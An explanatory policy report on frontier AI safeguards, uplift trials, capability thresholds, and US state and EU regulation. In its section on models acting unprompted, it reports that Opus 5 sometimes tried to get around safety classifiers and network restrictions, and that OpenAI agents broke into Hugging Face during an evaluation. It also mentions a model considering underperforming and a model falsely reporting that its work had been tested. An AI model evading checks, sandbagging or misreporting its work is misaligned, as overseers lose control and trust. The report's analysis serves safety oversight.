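Companies and governments also have no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, which contributed to the dispute in June. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure.

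### Real users whose intent is unclear

Anthropic's experience with customers shows that classifiers often receive requests with no correct answer. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one 30-day sweep, the company examined activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

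The report separately describes five biology cases. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm.

In two of the cases, the classifiers worked as designed. They blocked a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. They also limited a researcher planning bird flu experiments to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. But the platform behind the grant application later used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and its operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban. A block by one developer may therefore just send the user to a competitor.

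The classifiers allowed the work in the other three cases. In about an hour, a user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The proposed research aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. Two other researchers worked on toxins that might become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so they let most of this work through.

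Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the benefits of highly technical dual-use work while preventing the harm, because it can't reliably identify the user's intent. Anthropic has strong reasons to want classifiers to work, but it also sells vetted access, which the report recommends as the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities.

The cases are stronger evidence that users hide from Anthropic than that they mean harm. Anthropic doesn't serve the countries involved, so a scientist there with peaceful aims would also have to hide their location. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's reading of the conversations, and its report omits the names of institutions and most technical details.

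In the cyber cases, the harmful intent was much clearer. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, and criminals used Claude to steal data for extortion. These attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which could mean that their stricter safeguards deterred attackers or that Anthropic failed to detect those who got through. Either way, the cases show that attackers blocked from the strongest model can still get plenty of help from weaker ones.

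Ordinary requests can also be used to copy a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says that a model trained on a frontier model's answers, a process called distillation, can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if few of those answers concern either subject, because it mostly learns general reasoning. The new model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying, which is a reason to want independent confirmation that dangerous abilities transfer this way. If researchers confirm it, that will be direct evidence that dangerous and ordinary capabilities are entangled, and will mean that topic-based classifiers can't contain a capability on their own.

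### Access for vetted users

Anthropic's main routes to its models, as of September 2026, differ in who can use them and how much of the capability they provide.

| Route | Who can use it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public | The strongest general model, with offensive cyber work and dual-use biology blocked |
| Opus 5 | The public | A less capable model that can look for flaws in source code |
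| Cyber Verification Program | Approved security teams | Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber blocks; some Mythos-class access planned |
| Project Glasswing | Selected defenders of critical software and infrastructure | Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Approved life scientists | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer biology blocks |
| Claude Security | Business customers on Enterprise plans | Mythos 5's findings and suggested repairs, without direct access to the model |

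Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the same division when it released the next versions in September. It made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

OpenAI combines vetting and blocking in a similar way. It gives approved security professionals wider access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to its launch announcement, the company plans to expand access to GPT-6 Astra and loosen the model's cyber safeguards through another programme, Daybreak. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

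Claude Security restricts the model's output instead of relying only on who the user is. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer chooses a code repository, Mythos 5 scans it, and the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. This is a promising way to separate defensive uses from offensive ones, because many defenders need only the repair. The separation still depends on customers scanning their own code, since an attacker could also use a list of flaws in somebody else's program.

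Vetting favours people whom a company can easily check. An independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and a small laboratory may lack the security controls of a large institution. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that everyone relies on. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure such software, which may reach some of these people indirectly. Scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve have no legitimate way to get access.

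Governments can also affect who gets access. When the export controls ended, Anthropic first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that the government had approved. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait, even though attackers can exploit the same software flaws in any country.

Outsiders may also gain access to an approved account. In one of the criminal cases in Anthropic's September report, attackers stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider therefore has to keep monitoring how people use an account after approving it, even if its check on the original customer was sound.

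### Models that act without being asked

Screening users can't prevent a model from doing something harmful that no user requested. While monitoring its own employees' use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. It did so to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own, and stricter vetting of the employees would not have prevented it. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, but at that rate ten million responses could include up to 1,000 of them.

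The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also in an evaluation run by OpenAI. After incidents at both companies, the office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic to ask whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound network traffic in its evaluation environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs.

Classifiers can help where identity checks can't, because they can inspect a model's activity whoever is using it. But developers switch them off to measure everything a model can do. During those tests, safety depends on isolating the model from outside networks, limiting its tools and having someone watch what it does.

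## Human trials and developers' threshold decisions

Developers switch off safeguards during testing because the results help them decide which safeguards a model needs. To make that decision, they judge whether the model has passed a capability threshold, which describes what people could accomplish with its help. They cannot test this directly by asking people to make a weapon, so they rely on benchmark scores, testing by experts, and sometimes trials that compare people with and without the model.

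### From a benchmark score to a decision

Benchmarks are quick enough to run on every new model, and for a while low scores could rule out danger, because a model that knew less virology than a virologist was unlikely to replace one. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post published by METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models a test on human pathogens, and even the weakest scored 48.3%, well above the 31% that is enough to beat the median expert. When every model passes, the test can't rule out danger from any of them. Passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, because answering questions about an experiment is much easier than doing it.

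Expert testers use the model themselves and rate how much it would help someone make a weapon. Their ratings can mislead because most thresholds describe other kinds of users. When experts tested Mythos 5 on chemical weapons, Anthropic found that the model gave more help to people who already knew more. The model also presented invented figures as confidently as ones it had looked up. A beginner may not notice a suspicious figure that a chemist could recalculate.

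Trials with people measure uplift directly. Researchers set all participants the same task, but randomly give some a model and the others only the internet. The risk ratio is the model group's success rate divided by the internet-only group's. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the success rate.

Some studies report odds instead, which can make an effect look larger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the control group's odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. If, hypothetically, 20% of the control group had succeeded, then 54% of the model group did, which is 2.7 times the control group's rate.

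Finally, the developer has to decide whether this evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but researchers have not agreed how much uplift is significant, so two companies could get the same result from the same trial and make opposite decisions.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

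The largest public trial of this kind ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants internet access and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

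Participants worked alone with harmless materials for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

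Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the true success rate without models is 6.6%, that interval implies a rate with them of about 1.6% to 17%. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher success rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

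After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that models multiplied novices' chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because that interval runs from a decrease of about a quarter to more than a doubling, the trial neither demonstrates a dangerous effect nor rules one out.

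Some results suggested that the models helped. In the model group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Across four of the tasks, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. DNA assembly went less well, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

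Even a modest uplift on each task could matter if it multiplied over a project. Over three independent tasks, a 1.42-fold uplift on each would become about 2.9-fold, and a 2.62-fold uplift would become about 18-fold. But the researchers' estimated uplift for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35), so their data show no sign of compounding. They also didn't test a whole project, since participants didn't have to obtain restricted materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one workflow.

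Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. According to a METR post by someone who worked on the trial, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold effect is well outside the interval Hong and colleagues found. Their result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but much less so about other users or later models.

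### Newer models and more skilled users

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. Such trials are slow. This trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

In other trials, participants work at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was 4.16 times as high with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of this interval is almost exactly the top of the laboratory trial's. The most likely reason for the difference is that people can learn information from a model more easily than manual skill. Both groups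 in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the manual work.

That barrier would matter less if machines could do the manual work for novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites demonstrations in which systems built on language models planned and carried out physical experiments by themselves. A trial in which people do all the laboratory work can't measure the risk from this kind of automation.

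Reflection AI ran a trial with two 2026 models, its own Beam and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Twenty people without a science background, ten using each model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. An expert scored the plans on paper. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users 6.6, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, earned about 85% of that group's points.

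Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this, because it had no control group working without a model. The scores of zero do suggest that few novices can produce a workable plan in five hours. But a developer should worry more about the one person who scored 56 than about the median participant, since a single capable attacker could cause a catastrophe.

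There is even less evidence about experts. In Anthropic's trial on novel chemical agents, seven chemists used Mythos 5 and three used only the internet. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Yet the highest biological thresholds concern expert teams, and a trial with undergraduates provides very little evidence about them.

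### Why failed tests don't prove inability

A model that fails a test might have passed if the testers had tried harder, so a test result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Weak elicitation is one reason. In Zhang's trial, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have changed the result.

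Safeguards can also hide ability from outside testers. Jin and colleagues found that the filtering around one commercial model dropped 78.6% of responses without notice, which a careless tester could mistake for a lack of ability. Developers can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they haven't trained to refuse. But Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, though the company doesn't think this affected its conclusions.

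Testing a model with few attempts has a similar effect. Reflection AI had models design DNA fragments that could get past the screening used to catch dangerous orders. One model, Beam, averaged 27.9% across its attempts, but when only the best of three attempts counted, it scored 51.6% and rose from eleventh place to fifth. An attacker who can recognise a good answer could keep trying until one appears.

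Even a model that never succeeds in testing may succeed some of the time. Suppose it fails 30 times in a row. If its true success rate were 10%, the chance of this would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the rate were 5%, the chance would be 21%, so 30 failures would be unremarkable. The highest rate that the test can't exclude with 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

where n is the number of attempts without a success.

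| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A model that fails all 30 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of about 10%, which is high enough to help an attacker who can keep trying. This estimate assumes that attackers use the model the same way testers do. If they find a better prompt or give it better tools, the success rate may be higher, and no number of earlier failures would rule that out.

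Saturated tests hide differences in ability at the top of the scale. Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Anthropic's smart contract test, so even a much better model couldn't have scored higher.

### OpenAI's High and Critical decisions

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

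OpenAI has treated several models as High without claiming to have proved they were. It did so in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, because the model might be useful for biological and chemical weapons. In February 2026, it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

The decision on GPT-6 Astra began the same way but ended in a firm finding. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that the company paused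 any work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, although it considered its assessment preliminary.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this preliminary evidence, along with the Hugging Face incident, as a reason for more urgent work on monitoring and containment. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the assessment.

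The precaution was justified in this case. If OpenAI had waited for the firm finding, its staff would have spent several more weeks using a Critical model under weaker controls. But one confirmed case doesn't show how often such precautions are unnecessary.

Developers can also reach firm findings more easily in cybersecurity than in biology. Testers can let a model attack a copy of real software and see whether the attack works. Nobody can safely do the equivalent with a biological weapon, so developers may never learn whether a precautionary decision in biology was necessary.

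### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 decisions

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns known weapons, and its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having passed CB-1, though it finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model has done so. It concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

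The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, worked on protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat every team with one on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The teams had 16 hours to do work that expert graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

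This is suggestive, but six teams is a very small sample. If all six had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places on a given measure by chance one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

Anthropic found Mythos 5 weak at generating open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. It judged that the model couldn't replace most kinds of world-class expertise, though it thinks this may now be possible in a few areas. It also thinks the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team's work on novel weapons and materially improve the team's chances of success. The threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts, so a model can fall below it and still make existing experts considerably more dangerous.

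Anthropic added new biology classifiers to Fable 5 even though it had placed the underlying model below CB-2. In September, it also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and again released the public version with biological safeguards. This is sensible when the evidence is ambiguous, but it means the public can't conclude that a model below the threshold is safe without safeguards.

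Anthropic was more confident about AI research. It placed Mythos 5 below that threshold because the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones, and because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Its examples of the model's shortcomings include a false report that work had been tested from end to end. METR's outside testing supported the conclusion. Anthropic can observe this ability in its staff's daily work, which is much closer to real conditions than any biology test, but outsiders can't easily repeat the observation.

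### Precaution and marginal risk

OpenAI's decisions follow a precautionary approach, in which a company treats a model as having passed a threshold once it can no longer rule that out. Reflection AI assesses marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, which means the model does not materially increase the danger compared with similar open-weight models.

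A simple calculation shows where the approaches differ. Let p be the probability that a model has passed a dangerous threshold, L the expected loss from releasing such a model without safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards work perfectly, they are worth having when

p × L > C.

If L is 100 times C, a p of 1% is enough to break even. A company could use both approaches without contradiction, since the precautionary approach responds to uncertainty about p, and the marginal-risk approach gives a smaller L when attackers could do the same harm with another model.

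One practical reason for precaution is that safeguards take time to build. METR's post argues that companies should develop them before a trial shows an urgent need, since recent classifiers probably took months of work. Early use also lets developers find and reduce false alarms. The drawback is that "cannot rule out" will eventually apply to almost any capable model, because tests give only lower bounds on a model's capabilities. Unless a company says in advance how much evidence it needs to trigger or lift a precaution, it can restrict legitimate research indefinitely because of a doubt.

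The marginal-risk approach avoids restrictions that do little to reduce risk. If anyone can download Kimi K3, withholding an equally capable model denies it to ordinary users without doing much to stop attackers. CSIS argues for measuring how much closer a model brings a particular kind of attacker to a particular harm, and which obstacles remain. For example, help designing an experiment may be of little use to a novice with no materials but could matter a great deal to a well-equipped laboratory.

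How much risk a model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet, whereas Reflection AI compared Beam with another powerful model. If both models gave the same large uplift, Reflection AI's comparison would show no added risk. Small increases can also accumulate. If each release were 10% more helpful to attackers than the last, every developer could call its own contribution immaterial, but after ten releases models would be 2.6 times as helpful.

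Marginal risk is also hard to measure with trials developers can afford. A trial with ten people per model will miss all but very large differences, and failing to find a difference is not evidence that none exists. Missing a real difference has worse consequences for an open-weight model like Beam than for Astra or Mythos 5, because Reflection AI can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

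## What developers can certify under current laws and frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI each decided for itself how to judge whether a model was too dangerous. Some governments now require the largest developers to publish how they make that judgement. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California enacted the first US law on frontier AI safety in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models through its AI Act. Companies reporting under these laws must decide what they can truthfully say about a model's dangers.

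### How the laws define the danger

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk mainly by its outcome. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

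- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has almost the same definition. So does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in its engrossed version, which preceded the final Act.

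The definition leaves out some of what developers worry about. If a criminal used a model to write exploits but directed the attack personally, the cyberattack clause wouldn't seem to apply, however great the damage. The definition also doesn't list automated AI research. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, says California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

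SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answer by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same one. The exclusion covers a model that repeats a published protocol, but it is less clear whether it covers one that explains why a particular user's attempt failed.

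An earlier draft of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to a California State Assembly committee paper, amendments merged this definition into the one for catastrophic risk, so the final law depends less on describing what a model can do.

The EU AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk", which means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The market effect may come from the models' wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

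In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For weapons, this means assessing whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do.

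### Which models and developers the laws cover

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the company's revenue. The Commission can also designate models below that level as posing systemic risk.

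These thresholds are far above the compute used in the public filtering experiments. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. A model at the state threshold takes about 4,400 times as much compute, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how filtering would affect such a model.

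The state laws cover whole models and define danger mostly by outcome, so they don't have to specify which of a model's abilities are dangerous. A developer that removed all virology from a covered model would still have the same duties. The EU Act gives such a developer a little more room, because a company can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. Conversely, a smaller model trained on a frontier model's answers might be dangerous and still fall below the compute thresholds.

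| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments for each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | Similar to New York, plus an annual independent audit | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
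| **Outside checks** | No audit; developers state how far third parties took part | No audit; a state office can add reporting rules | Audit of compliance and internal controls | The Commission can demand information and test models |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
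| **Position in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, framework and audit duties in January 2028 | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's penalties were much larger before the amendment, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

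SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests to use. The EU code likewise has signatories define risk tiers in terms of capabilities. It also asks for a safety margin because tests might not bring out a model's full capabilities and attackers might get around its safeguards.

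### A near miss that SB 53 didn't cover

Defining danger by outcome can exclude events that reveal a danger without causing a catastrophe. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

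Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, didn't cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote it, considers this omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

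California has since sued OpenAI under a more general law. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state filed the suit on 16 November, alleging unfair or fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance. The attorney general's office claims that OpenAI knew some models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This claim concerns the company's conduct, so the state doesn't have to distinguish the models' dangerous abilities from their ordinary ones. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

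### Four statements a developer might certify

A sentence such as "the model is safe to release" could rest on any of four more specific statements, which need different evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is absent | Failures by strong testers who have no safeguards in their way and can add tools or further training | Repeat the tests with full access to the model, then try new ones |
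| The capability is present but blocked | Results with safeguards on and off, serious attempts to get past them, and good security for the weights | Attack the released version and confirm that it matches the one the developer tested |
| The added risk is small | A controlled trial against a stated alternative, such as the internet | Check the alternative, the number of participants and the plan for analysing the results |
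| The company followed its stated procedure | Records of tests, decisions and approvals | Compare the records with the published procedure and interview staff |

The absence of a capability is the hardest of these to establish for a capable model. Ruling out a success rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. If an expert needed half an hour to grade each answer, grading would take 1,500 hours for a single task, and the result would apply only to the methods the testers tried. An open-weight developer would also have to show that the capability stays absent after an attacker retrains the model.

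Showing that a capability is present but blocked is easier than showing that it is absent, provided the auditor can test the model with and without its safeguards. If the model completes 80% of a set of dangerous tasks without safeguards and 2% with them, the safeguards are evidently preventing most of the help. If it completes 2% both times, the auditor learns nothing about the safeguards, because the model may lack the capability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. An auditor who can test only the public version gets 2% in both cases and can't tell them apart.

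This kind of certificate can also go out of date quickly. Developers change classifiers after release, as Google apparently did with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and someone may find a new way around them. An auditor would have to certify a particular configuration on a particular date and retest whenever the developer changed the configuration.

Showing that a model adds little risk usually takes more trial participants than developers can recruit. If 5% of a control group succeeded at a task, a trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. The largest public laboratory trial had 153 participants in total. An auditor should reject a claim about added risk if the developer doesn't specify the alternative to which the model is being compared.

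Illinois chose to have auditors check whether a company followed its own procedure, which is the most practical thing to audit. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the final Act requires an annual audit of compliance and internal controls.

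A company can pass this kind of audit with a dangerous model. Suppose its framework treats a capability as absent after ten failed attempts. If the model fails all ten, the company can release it and the auditor can truthfully certify that the company followed its procedure, although the model might still succeed up to 26% of the time. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as moving from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That description is accurate for compliance, but an audit of compliance doesn't necessarily test whether the model is dangerous.

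All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer wouldn't break the law just because such an assessment turned out to be wrong. But a developer that certified that a model lacked a dangerous capability after only ten attempts to elicit it would have trouble calling that reasonable if its own staff had warned that the test was too weak.

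### A safety case for a public model

Suppose a company wants to certify that "this public model gives no serious help with biological weapons". The model runs on the company's servers and is known to be good at biology, so the company relies on classifiers. A short safety case might have these steps:

1. **Define the claim.** It covers one version of the model, used by people without vetted access. Help is "serious" if it at least doubles the chance that someone with a science degree could make and release a dangerous pathogen, compared with using only the internet.
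2. **List the routes to a weapon.** Biosecurity experts identify the ways such a person might proceed and the steps that usually stop them.
3. **Test the model without safeguards.** The results show which of those steps it could help with.
4. **Test the safeguards.** Outside testers spend a stated number of days trying to get the same help from the public version.
5. **Show that the answers the model still gives don't add up to serious help.** This is the step where entanglement weakens the case.
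6. **Close other routes to the capability.** The company shows that it protects the weights, monitors vetted accounts and applies suitable safeguards to any fallback model.
7. **State what would end the claim.** Examples are a universal jailbreak, a change to the classifiers or cheap access to automated laboratories.

The fifth step is difficult because the public model still helps with ordinary biology. Suppose a project has three ordinary laboratory steps, each with a 60% chance of success, and two hard steps, each with a 5% chance. The steps are independent, and the classifiers block all help with the hard ones. If the model raises the chance of success at each ordinary step to 80%, the chance of completing the project rises from 0.054% (0.6³ × 0.05²) to 0.128% (0.8³ × 0.05²).

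The model has multiplied the chance of success by about 2.4, so the claim fails even though the classifiers made no mistakes. If the company had defined serious help as more than one extra success per 1,000 attempts, the same model would have passed, because it adds only about 0.7 per 1,000. An auditor therefore has to examine the definition as closely as the test results.

The company could try to support the claim by also blocking help with ordinary laboratory work, but this would make the model much less useful to biologists. It could instead run a trial in which people attempt harmless versions of the whole project with the public model. The large laboratory trial can't replace this one because its participants didn't attempt a whole project.

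The company could much more easily support the narrower claim that the public version refuses direct requests for help with the listed hard steps, and that outside testers couldn't reliably get around these refusals in ten days. That claim is useful, but it doesn't show how much an attacker gains from everything else the model can do.

An open-weight developer would need a different case, because it can't rely on classifiers or withdraw the claim once people have downloaded the model. Its fourth step would have to show that the dangerous knowledge is missing and hard to restore. Entanglement would weaken two steps, since the remaining biology knowledge might help a user directly and might also help the model reconstruct what the developer removed.

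### Voluntary frameworks and proposals for outside assessment

In the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy now relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safety work the company plans to do, and Risk Reports, which combine evidence about capabilities, threats and safeguards to judge the overall risk.

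A Risk Report is closer to a safety case than a list of test scores is, because readers can follow how Anthropic gets from the scores to its conclusion. However, they still depend on Anthropic's choice of evidence. The policy's thresholds concern real-world outcomes, so saying that a model falls below one of them is partly a forecast.

The state laws penalise a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under them. That framework may differ from the developer's voluntary policies, which the laws don't automatically make binding. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. New York's law may slightly reduce this incentive to be vague, because it requires developers to describe their approach "in detail" and gives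 a state office power to make further rules.

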